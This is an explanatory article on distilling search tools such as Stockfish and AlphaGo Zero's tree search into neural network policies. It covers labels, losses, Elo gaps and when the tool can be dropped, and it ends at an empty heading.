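# Distilling a search or verification tool into a learned policy, and deciding when to drop the tool

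## What it means to distil a tool into a policy

In machine learning, distillation means training one system on the outputs of another that is stronger or slower. The system that supplies the outputs is often a neural network, but it can also be an external program such as a chess engine, a solver, a simulator, a test suite or a proof checker. Engineers run the program on many situations, record its outputs, and train a network to produce the same outputs from the situation alone. The external program is the *tool* and the network is the *student*. If the training goes well, the student can replace the tool, though perhaps not in every situation, and the engineers then have to decide whether to keep running the tool at all.

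Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted the accuracy of an ensemble, a group of models with averaged predictions, without running every member for every user, so they trained one small network to match the larger system's output probabilities. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match a large network's probabilities. The large network made 67. The probabilities helped because they also indicate which wrong answers were close. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the underlying idea to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006.

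Hinton's large network computes its answer in one pass, as the student does. A search or a solver tries out possibilities, often thousands of them, and the student has to reach the same answer without trying any.

### A position with three moves

Suppose a chess player has three legal moves. Move A wins a pawn, move B retreats, and move C gives up a rook for no visible gain. A *tree search* chooses among them by exploring each move, the opponent's replies, the player's answers to those replies, and so on. Here it finds that A lets the opponent trap the player's queen, B keeps the game level, and C forces checkmate.

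These findings are *values*, estimates of how well things will turn out. On a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the *action-values* might be 0.05 for A, 0.50 for B and 1.00 for C. The *state-value*, the value of the position under best play, is then 1.00. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) runs many simulated continuations and gives more of them to moves that have done well so far. After 100 simulations it might have visited A 10 times, B 20 times and C 70 times, so it plays C, the most visited move.

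A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over the available actions. The search's visit shares define a policy, though they take a lot of compute to produce. A network that maps the board to three probabilities is also a policy.

| Move | Action-value from the search | Share of search visits | Student before training on the search | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
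| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The student in the table started with little more than the pattern that winning a pawn tends to be good. Training on the search's results for this position and millions of others moved it towards C. But in a position outside the training set, it relies only on patterns. If one defending pawn is shifted by a square, the rook sacrifice may fail. A search finds the refutation as it explores, but the student gets the position right only if training has made its output depend on that square.

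### Why anyone would want to drop the tool

Every call to a tool takes time and costs money. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues used a tree search that needed seconds to pick one action in a video game that runs at 60 frames per second. The network they distilled from it picked an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second on the same computer. The search also needed the internal state of the game emulator, which ordinary players cannot access. The network needed only the last four frames on the screen, so it could play in settings where the search could not run.

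Most of the computation a student requires happens before anyone uses it. Guo and colleagues spent a few days on each game, having the search play it 800 times to provide training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess engine Stockfish label 15.3 billion pairs of position and move at 50 milliseconds each, which is roughly 8,864 days of engine time without parallel machines. If preparing the student takes time F, a call to the tool takes t and a call to the student takes s, the student saves time overall once the number of calls passes F/(t − s). That number is very large for Ruoss and colleagues, who wanted to test how well transformers can plan, not to save computing time. At about 30 legal moves per position, the engine could have chosen moves in about half a billion positions in the time it spent on labels.

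The student that Guo and colleagues described in 2014 outscored DQN, a network that learned by trial and error and was then the best real-time Atari player, on six of seven games, but it scored below its own search on all seven. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), the student guides the search, and the resulting stronger search labels data for the next student. AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used such a loop to go from random play to a 100–0 win over the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chess networks that play without any search have since become a separate line of research. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski put these networks at up to human master strength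 and describe the usual recipe as fitting a network to a slower, stronger teacher and then freezing it.

### Teacher, adviser, checker

AlphaGo Zero used search both to produce training targets and to choose moves during play. A system can use search for one of these purposes without the other, so whether we can drop the tool depends on which use we would end.

A tool is a *teacher* when it supplies the labels used to train a policy, called the student. When engineers drop a teacher, they stop collecting its labels, which doesn't immediately change how the system in use behaves. Performance suffers later if the situations change and nobody can label the new ones. The student also keeps defects it learned from the teacher. In the submarine game Seaquest, rescuing divers earns points only after the player has collected six of them and surfaced. This takes longer than the 300 steps that Guo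 and colleagues' search looked ahead, so the search didn't pursue those points and the student didn't learn to do so from its labels.

An *adviser* helps choose each action while the system is in use, so dropping it changes behaviour at once. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated the adviser's contribution from the teacher's in MuZero, a game-playing and control agent that uses MCTS in training and in use. On a scale where 0% is a random policy and 100% is the full agent, agents that had search throughout training but not afterwards scored a median of 90.3% across eight tasks. Search in use made a large difference on two of the tasks, Go on a small board and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum.

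The teacher and the adviser need not be the same program. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built an agent for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for competitions between programs. The student learned to copy the moves of NeteaseOPD, the runner-up in the 2022 competition. During play, Rubin added a search that samples cards the opponent might hold, tries out plans for a whole turn and scores the results with the student's value estimates. NeteaseOPD was the teacher and the search was the adviser, so the effect of removing one is little evidence of the effect of removing the other.

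A *checker* accepts or rejects finished work. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. A test suite accepts any program that passes its tests, including a program with a bug that no test covers. Without the checker, work either reaches users unchecked or is screened by a *learned judge*, a model trained to predict the checker's verdict without running it. Dropping an adviser makes a system's results visibly worse, but a system without its checker may look unchanged until somebody uses a bad proof or a broken program.

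One program can fill all of these roles. A team training a coding agent can use a test suite to score attempts during training, let the agent run the same tests while it works, and require a pass before any change goes live. To save time, the team might reasonably stop letting the agent run the tests while it works, but still require a pass before any change goes live.

### Agreement and the tool gap

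*Agreement* is how closely the student's outputs match the tool's on the same inputs. The simplest measure is the share of positions in which both prefer the same action. Where both put out probabilities, the usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average, over actions drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over the actions a

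KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q match exactly. It also depends on the order of P and Q. In the three-move position, let P be the search's visit shares (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) and Q the trained student's probabilities (0.20, 0.20, 0.60). With natural logarithms, KL(P ‖ Q), the *forward* direction, is 0.039, and KL(Q ‖ P), the *reverse*, is 0.046. For a student that puts 0.998 on move C and 0.001 on each of the others, the forward divergence is 1.27 and the reverse is 0.34. Both students prefer the search's move, so the simple measure gives them the same score.

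The forward direction penalises a student heavily for giving almost no probability to a move that the tool rates as promising. The reverse direction lets the student settle on one of the tool's preferred moves and drop the rest. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that the two directions can favour different solutions when the student is not flexible enough to match its target exactly. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation in language models, says that training on the reverse divergence can give accurate students that lack diversity.

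The *tool gap* is the performance of a system with the tool minus the performance of the same system without it. It measures what the tool still adds. In games the common unit is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

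For d = 200 this gives 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, which matches the worked value in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of opponents that produced them. The best student of Ruoss and colleagues has a rating of 2895 from online games against humans and 2299 from a tournament among programs, so both ratings used to calculate a tool gap have to come from the same pool. Draws can also make differences in strength harder to measure. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that the Elo-based system in correspondence chess did not separate elite players well because drawn games carried so little information.

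Rubin's card-game agent is a clear example of a tool gap. Against ByteRL, the 2022 champion, the agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games with search and 26.8% without it. If these win rates are treated as expected scores in the Elo formula, search adds about 184 points against this opponent. Dropping the search would not have brought the agent under the competition's 256-megabyte memory limit, because the network and its software alone took about 535 megabytes.

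A student can agree with the tool on nearly every move and still perform much worse. Suppose the student picks the tool's move in 49 of the 50 positions in a typical game, which is 98% agreement. If its one different move loses the game, the student loses every game against an opponent that the tool always beats.

The rate at which a student agrees with the search counts every position equally, even though some positions affect the result of a game more than others. Anthony and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in the board game Hex. They trained two students on the same 100,000 positions, one to predict the move that the search chose and the other to match the search's visit shares. The first failed to predict the search's move in 47.0% of cases and the second in 47.7%, yet the second was about 50 Elo stronger. They suggest that training on visit shares penalises a mistake between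 two nearly equal moves only lightly, so the student learns more from positions where the choice matters. After training on 300,000 more positions, many of the kind it would reach in its own play, the second student won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so its low agreement at the start was a poor guide to how strong it could become.

Other proxies for playing strength fail in similar ways. A network that Silver and colleagues trained on human expert games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played much worse. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned one version of their chess network only on tactical puzzles. It improved more on puzzles than any other version in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo in playing strength.

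## Choosing which of the tool's outputs to learn: Stockfish copied into a transformer

For any chess position, Stockfish can supply the best move, a value for the position, or a separate value for every legal move. Engineers training a student to replace it have to choose which of these outputs to use as labels. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained students on each of the three, using the same engine, games and type of network, a transformer (the design behind most language models). The students' playing strength differed by several hundred Elo points depending on the choice of label. Because of a detail in how the labels were recorded, the best student was also unable to finish some games that it had practically won.

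### From games to labels

The researchers downloaded 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023. They extracted every position and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each position to estimate its state-value, then 50 milliseconds on each legal move, of which there are usually about 30. This second pass produced the 15.3 billion action-values and accounts for the 8,864 days of engine time. The move with the highest action-value became the best-move label, and the researchers broke ties arbitrarily.

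Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted these scores to win percentages with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of ten pawns becomes 97.5%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. The researchers recorded all of these cases as 100%.

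A normal chess search spends most of its time on promising moves. The labelling instead split Stockfish's time evenly among the legal moves, because action-values require an estimate for the bad moves too. In the study's tournament, Stockfish was rated 2935 with a normal search of 1.5 seconds per position, and 2711 with roughly the same total time split evenly. The student's teacher was therefore 224 Elo weaker than the same engine in normal use.

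### Three targets and the policies they give

In the three-move position from the previous section, move A lost the queen (0.05), move B kept the game level (0.50) and move C forced mate (1.00). The best-move label for this position is C, and the state-value label is 1.00. The action-value labels are three records, one for each move.

A student of best moves reads the position s and gives a probability to each of the 1,968 moves that the notation can express. If a* is the engine's move, the loss is

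−log P(a* | s)

which is small when the student gives a* a high probability. To play, the student picks the legal move with the highest probability, so it needs one evaluation of the network per turn.

A student of state-values predicts V(s), the value of a position for the player to move. To choose a move, a program tries each legal move a, the network evaluates the resulting position T(s, a), and the student picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

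chosen move = argmin over a of V(T(s, a))

A student of action-values reads the position and a candidate move together and predicts Q(s, a). It picks the move with the highest prediction:

chosen move = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

Both value students need one evaluation per legal move, or about 30 per turn. Ruoss and colleagues describe all three students as playing without search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes the two value students as searches of depth one. That seems fair at least for the state-value student, which evaluates the positions one move ahead.

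All three students also rely on a program that lists the legal moves. When the action-value student could choose from all 1,968 moves, it chose a legal one in only 0.5% of test positions, because Stockfish gives no values for illegal moves and training never adjusted the student's outputs for them. The best-move student chose a legal move in 99.5% of positions. Anyone who drops a tool should check whether the student still needs something else that came with it, such as a simulator or a list of valid actions.

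### Value bins and the smoothed loss

Ruoss and colleagues treated learning a value as a classification problem, rather than taking the obvious approach of having the network output one number and minimising the squared error. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to give a probability to each bin. The network's estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities.

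Ordinary classification puts the whole label on one bin, so a student that is one bin off pays the same penalty as a student that is a hundred bins off. The researchers used a loss called HL-Gauss, which spreads each label over neighbouring bins in the shape of a normal distribution. Suppose y is the tool's value, w is the width of a bin, σ is the standard deviation of the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bin centred at z_i receives the share

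q_i = Φ((z_i + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((z_i − w/2 − y)/σ)

and the loss is −Σ q_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability that the student gives to bin i. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, recommend setting σ relative to the bin width and mostly use 0.75w. If the tool's value lies in the middle of a bin, that bin gets 49.5% of the label, each neighbour gets 23% and the next bin on either side gets 2%. With 128 bins, σ is about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Ruoss and colleagues print 0.05, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

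Farebrother and colleagues report that HL-Gauss narrowed the performance gap between a 270-million-parameter chess student and Stockfish by 70%, compared with squared error. In the smaller tests by Ruoss and colleagues, the student solved 82.0% of puzzles with HL-Gauss, 80.6% with ordinary classification and 80.8% with squared error. Each percentage comes from 1,000 puzzles and has a standard error of more than one point, so these results are weak evidence of any difference between the three losses. How often the student picked Stockfish's move is more informative, because it was measured on about 62,000 positions. The student did so about 62% of the time with either HL-Gauss or ordinary classification, and 58.9% of the time with squared error. So classification helped, but it isn't clear that HL-Gauss's smoothing made a difference for a student of this size. Varying the number of bins between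 16 and 256 made little difference.

### Which target gave the strongest student

To compare targets, the researchers trained students with 9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on positions from one million games. Rank correlation in the table measures how closely the student's ordering of all the legal moves matches Stockfish's. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The Elo figures are relative to the best-move student in the same column.

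| Target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Rank correlation | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

When all the students learn from the same games, the one trained on action-values does clearly better than the others, because it gets many more labels per position. One million games yield about 1.6 billion action-values but only about 55 million labels of each of the other two kinds. When the researchers gave every student 40 million labels instead, the action-value student did only as well as the state-value student, within the margin of error.

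The best-move student stayed about 250 Elo behind even in the control. In the three-move example, its label is the same whether move B is a safe draw or a disaster, so the student learns nothing about how bad a mistake would be. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. Their suspicion fits the Hex experiment by Anthony and colleagues, in which visit shares made better labels than chosen moves.

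Making the student bigger does not seem to fix the problem. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter student on more than 500 million of the same best-move labels. It picked Stockfish's top move in 56.3% of test positions, almost exactly as often as the small student in the table. The comparison is rough because they used a newer version of Stockfish as the reference and did not restrict their student to legal moves.

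Which labels to choose depends on what is scarce. Forty million action-values cover about 1.4 million positions, while forty million state-values need forty million positions. Both take about 23 days of engine time. If situations are hard to collect and calls to the tool are fast, action-values provide far more training data per situation. If situations are plentiful and the tool is the bottleneck, state-values are as good, provided that a simulator can produce the situation that follows each action. If the finished system can run only one evaluation per decision, the student has to predict a policy directly, and then it's probably worth keeping the tool's scores for the alternatives as well as its top-ranked action.

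The best-move labels also took the most engine time, because the researchers had Stockfish evaluate every legal move separately to produce each one. Forty million labels took roughly 680 days of engine time. A single ordinary call to Stockfish would have returned a best move in much less time, and from a stronger search.

This ranking may not hold for small datasets. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks of about 7 million parameters and positions from 100,000 games. Their best-move student rated 1467, their state-value student 1078 and their action-value student 1521. The state-value student may have done worst because it has to compare about 30 predictions that are often close together, so small errors change its choice. It may need a lot of data before its values are accurate enough to be useful.

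Ye and colleagues also tried a fourth kind of label, the engine's predicted continuation. Their student, DiffuSearch, predicts the engine's next four moves and the positions between them, then plays the first move. It uses diffusion, starting from a scrambled sequence and correcting it over 20 steps. Trained on the same 100,000 games, it reached a rating of 1995, which is 474 points above the action-value student.

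Most of this gain, though, came from learning how moves change the board rather than from the engine's judgement. Any program that knows the rules can show the student these changes. In tests with 10,000 games, a best-move student agreed with Stockfish in 22.1% of positions and DiffuSearch in 41.3%. When Ye and colleagues replaced all the moves after the first with random ones, but kept the positions that the random moves actually led to, DiffuSearch still reached 39.5%. An ordinary transformer that wrote out the same continuations from left to right reached only 27.4%, so the extra labels helped little without a suitable network.

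### Which positions to label, and how carefully

Ruoss and colleagues tried giving Stockfish more than 50 milliseconds per label, up to half a second, and found no clear improvement. Their small student solved 84.0% of puzzles when trained on the 50-millisecond labels and 83.3% when trained on the half-second labels. A larger student might make better use of more accurate labels.

The choice of training positions affected puzzle accuracy much more than the choice of target or loss. The researchers normally drew positions evenly from a set without duplicates. When they instead drew positions as often as they occur in real games, common openings were repeated many times, and puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They attributed the drop to the loss of variety.

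A student is also weaker in kinds of positions that its training data leaves out. In Chess960, where the pieces move normally but the back row is shuffled at the start, the 9-million-parameter student was rated 1539 against Lichess bots, compared with 2054 in standard chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained their student, MAV, on data that included more than a billion Chess960 positions. MAV matched the largest student of Ruoss and colleagues in standard chess and was 70 Elo ahead of it in Chess960.

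### The student against its teacher

For the main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter student on all 15.3 billion action-values. It rated 2299 in their tournament, and Stockfish with the labelling time limit rated 2711. The formula from the previous section turns the difference of 412 points into an expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(412/400)) ≈ 0.085

So the student should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against its teacher, and about 2.5 against Stockfish when Stockfish can divide 1.5 seconds freely.

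The student solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and its teacher solved 99.8%. These solve rates make the two look closer than they are, because the student failed 23 times as often (4.6% versus 0.2%) and one failure can be enough to lose a game.

In return, the student was much faster, averaging 57 milliseconds per move on 1,000 opening positions, compared with 1,525 for the teacher. The researchers ran the networks on a specialised AI chip, so the ratio reflects their set-up more than the amount of computation required in general.

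It is unclear whether a bigger student would match Stockfish. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the tournament rating from 2025 to 2259, but doubling the size again added only 40 points. The student did not reach this strength by memorising, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that they distilled a good approximation of Stockfish, and that closing the remaining gap may take a different architecture or training method.

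### Why it rates 2895 against humans

On Lichess, the same student reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which the researchers call grandmaster level, and 2299 against bots. Within one pool, a player rated 596 points above an opponent would be expected to score 97%, so the two ratings can't both measure the student's strength on a common scale.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, few people on Lichess play against bots, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Second, humans tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on and give the student time to throw away a win. Third, the student makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots exploit more reliably. Strong players who reviewed its games described its style as aggressive and optimistic, and found that most of its losses to bots each came from a single tactical blunder.

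The researchers did not test which explanation is right, and the answer matters to anyone thinking of replacing the engine. The difference is mostly an artefact if the ratings against humans and bots have drifted apart, but if the student blunders and humans fail to notice, it has a real weakness that a test against humans would miss. Until someone tests this, the rating against bots is the safer guide for any use in which errors are likely to be exploited.

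The researchers set the tournament's scale so that this student's rating would equal its Lichess rating against bots, so the tournament rating of 2299 doesn't independently confirm the Lichess one. Better evidence comes from Stockfish, the teacher, which was rated 2711 in the tournament and 2713 against Lichess bots. The two scales therefore agree well at the top.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above ratings from games played in person, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of classical chess.

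### Two defects in the student's play

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The student's input is a standard text description of the board, which includes the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights but leaves out earlier positions. The student therefore can't detect when an otherwise winning move would repeat a position for the third time and draw the game. More accurate labels would not have helped, because games with different histories can reach the same description, and the student has to give the same output for all of them.

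Ruoss and colleagues added a check outside the network that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. This covers the move that completes the repetition but doesn't help the network avoid repetitions earlier. Changing the input is a more thorough fix. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives its network the previous seven positions along with the current one.

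The labels caused the other defect. The researchers recorded every forced mate as 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in twenty have the same label. The top bin also includes every position with an advantage of more than about 13 pawns. In these positions, the student rates several moves as equally good. It may start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and keep switching until it draws by accident or makes a mistake. In one game against a human, the 9-million-parameter student passed over a mate in three for a mate in five, which would have been harmless if it had been certain to complete the longer mate.

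To fix this, the researchers used Stockfish again. If the student's top five moves all have predicted values above 99%, Stockfish checks that they are really winning and chooses among them. The student's published results against humans and bots therefore include Stockfish's help in won positions. The researchers give no rating for the student without this help, so we don't know how much it helped.

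With better labels, a model can finish won games without an engine, as Schultz and colleagues' MAV does. They trained it to predict the engine's chosen move as well as the action-values. When many moves have a value near 100%, the extra label indicates which of them the engine would play. But another of their models, trained on search data that left out the quickest wins, sometimes shuffled its pieces aimlessly in winning positions, and they ended its test games early once either side was 12 pawns ahead.

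Another option is to give a quick mate a slightly higher value than a slow one. This would only work with separate bins for mates, because values that differ by a fraction of a percent would otherwise both fall in the top bin. Engineers in other fields should also look for cases where a tool reports different results but the labels record them as the same.

### Searchless chess since then

The strongest searchless results now come from other networks. Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament that included the DeepMind students, with the largest student's rating fixed at 2299, as before. Their 191-million-parameter network, which learned from Leela Chess Zero's search, reached a rating of 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. It reached 2374 when it picked a move from a single evaluation, using less than 2% of the computation that the 270-million-parameter student needed per move. Stockfish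 did not take part, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of the original gap remains.

Ratings from different papers don't help here either, because the same student gets very different numbers. In *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on chess networks that follow instructions about style, that student rates 2505 in games against Stockfish, and the 136-million-parameter student rates higher, at 2584. Full engines have much higher ratings, but these come from yet another pool. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026.

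Schultz and colleagues rated searchless students and Stockfish in the same pool. MAV's rating was 2923 and the 270-million-parameter student's was 2926, although MAV has ten times as many parameters and learned from more than three times as many chess action-values. Stockfish, at its highest skill level and with two seconds per move, was rated 3474. At those ratings, either student would score about 4 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

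## Learning from tree search, and playing without it

The students in the previous section learned to copy Stockfish, which did not improve as they trained. In AlphaGo Zero, the student network guides the search it learns from, so both improve together. Without the search, however, the trained network is about two thousand Elo points weaker than the full program. Part of this gap may exist because the network is trained to guide a search, not to play alone.

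### The AlphaGo Zero loop

For a position s, the network that Silver and colleagues trained outputs a probability for every move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search builds a tree of positions that can follow from s. For each move a in the tree, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has evaluated beyond that move. One simulation has three steps:

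1. Starting from s, the search keeps taking the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a) until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position once, which gives a value and a probability for each of its moves.
3. The search carries the value back along the path, adds one visit to every move on it and updates each Q.

The term U is an exploration bonus:

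U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The constant c sets how much the search explores. The bonus is large for moves the network gives a high probability and shrinks as a move is visited more often, so simulations mostly follow the network at first and later mostly follow the values the search has found.

In the three-move position from the first section, the untrained student gave a probability of 0.60 to move A (which loses the queen), 0.30 to move B (the quiet retreat) and 0.10 to move C (the winning sacrifice). Suppose that after 16 simulations the visits are 9, 5 and 2, the average values are −0.20, 0.00 and 0.30, and c is 1. The bonuses are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.13, and adding them to the average values gives totals of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.43. The search visits C next because it has the highest total, although the network gave it the lowest probability.

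AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move in training, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The visit counts at s then become the policy target:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s, b)^(1/τ), summed over the moves b

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favors the most visited moves. With visits of 10, 20 and 70, τ = 1 gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and τ = 0.5 gives 0.02, 0.07 and 0.91. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to C. For the first 30 moves, the program samples its move from π with τ = 1 so that its games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at s, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search can try moves to which the network gives little probability.

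The program plays both sides to the end of the game. Each position then gets a result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k · (sum of the squared weights)

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a. The middle term equals the forward divergence KL(π ‖ p) plus a constant that the network can't change. The last term, with k = 0.0001, keeps the weights small to limit overfitting.

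### One update with numbers

A network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss's middle term with respect to a move's score is p − π, so a training step changes each score in proportion to π − p. The table shows one step of size 1 applied directly to the scores in the three-move position.

| Move | Network before | Visits | Target π (τ = 1) | Change in score | Network after |
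|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.60 | 0.22 |

The middle term falls from 1.90 to 1.35. Its minimum is 0.80, which it would reach if the network matched the target exactly. Move B gains probability even though its score drops, because A's score drops further. In real training, each step changes weights that all positions share and averages over 2,048 positions, so one position has a much smaller effect.

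Suppose the value v was 0.10 and the program played C and won. The first term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and the update raises v. But at τ = 1 the program plays A in one game in ten, and then it will probably lose. When it does, z = −1 and the update lowers v, even though the position is a forced win. Over many games, v comes to estimate how often the program wins from positions like this, given how it actually plays.

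In the next search, the exploration bonus for C starts out more than twice as large. The search confirms the sacrifice sooner and can run more simulations deeper in the tree.

Silver and colleagues also guarded against bad updates. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one, both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. If the two were equally strong, the win rate over 400 games would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the new network would have to score more than two standard errors above even to replace the current best by luck. The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. A second, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games.

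### Why the search can teach the network that guides it

AlphaGo Zero's loop is a form of expert iteration, the method of Anthony and colleagues. Expert iteration makes progress only if the guided search is clearly better than the student and training then closes much of the gap.

In the Hex experiments, a search guided by the student won 97% of games against the plain search that the student had copied. Running the network made the search half as fast, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against plain search with the original number.

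Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what kind of target the visit counts are. They proved that AlphaGo Zero's selection rule moves the visit shares towards the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P ‖ y), with λ = c√N / (N + number of moves)

where N is the number of simulations. The first part rewards policies that choose high-value moves, and the second penalises policies that drop moves the network rated as likely. The solution is

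y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and the network's opinion counts for less. With the values from the 16-simulation example, the formula gives A 0.24, B 0.19 and C 0.58. If the values stayed the same up to 1,600 simulations, C would get about 0.95.

So the targets from a small search partly repeat the student's own policy. Visit counts also make poor targets when simulations are few. A good move found late needs many more visits before its share reflects its value, the shares can only be ratios of small whole numbers, and training can't raise the probability of a move the search never tries. Grill and colleagues therefore computed y from the values and used it in place of the visit shares. Their version outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, and it still performed well at small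 budgets where the original did badly. The same change is worth considering when distilling a search that runs only a few simulations per label.

### Ratings with and without the search

Silver and colleagues rated the 40-day program in a tournament with five seconds per move. It rated 5,185 with search, while the raw network, which plays the move with the highest probability, rated 3,055. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points corresponds to an expected score of about one point in 211,000 games. This figure is inferred from a chain of results against players of intermediate strength and couldn't be checked directly, but the raw network clearly has almost no chance against the full program.

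The raw network's rating of 3,055 may be strong enough for some uses. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 with a search running on 176 graphics processors, rated 3,144 in the same tournament. Using one evaluation per move, the raw network would be expected to score about 37% against it.

The gap also overstates how far the student fell short of its teacher, because the network trained on searches of 0.4 seconds, while the program in the tournament had more than ten times as long to search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) shows this more clearly by giving ratings at several search budgets. Braun trained a chess network with 6.32 million parameters on eight graphics processors for two and a half days and measured it against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits.

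| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The full gap is 1,593 points. But the searches that supplied the training targets used 300 to 800 visits, so the teacher's strength was probably between 2,456 and 2,925, roughly 800 to 1,270 points above the student. That is still a large shortfall for a network trained only to reproduce these searches and the results of their games.

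### Why copying a search is not training to play alone

Most of the shortfall probably arises because one pass through a network can't do everything that hundreds of simulations do. Miłosz and colleagues point to two further causes, which come from the training data and might disappear with better training.

The first is that visit counts are a by-product of searching. In the three-move position, A received 10 visits because the network gave it a high probability and the search took several visits to find the trap. A network that guides a search should give A some probability so that the search checks it, but this doesn't help a network that plays without search.

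The best move for a player that searches may also be the wrong move for a network alone. The rook sacrifice wins only if the player finds the rest of the mating sequence. A search will find it on the following turns, but a network that can't would do better with the quiet retreat. The value targets have a similar problem. In AlphaGo Zero, z is the result of a game in which both sides searched, so v estimates the winning chances of a player that searches.

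The other cause is the training positions, which come from games where a search chose almost every move. When the network plays alone, it makes mistakes that the search would have avoided, and then has to play from kinds of positions it has rarely seen. This difference between the situations in training and in use is called *covariate shift*. Anthony and colleagues partly avoid it by having the student choose the moves without search and using the search only to label the positions.

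### How mistakes add up

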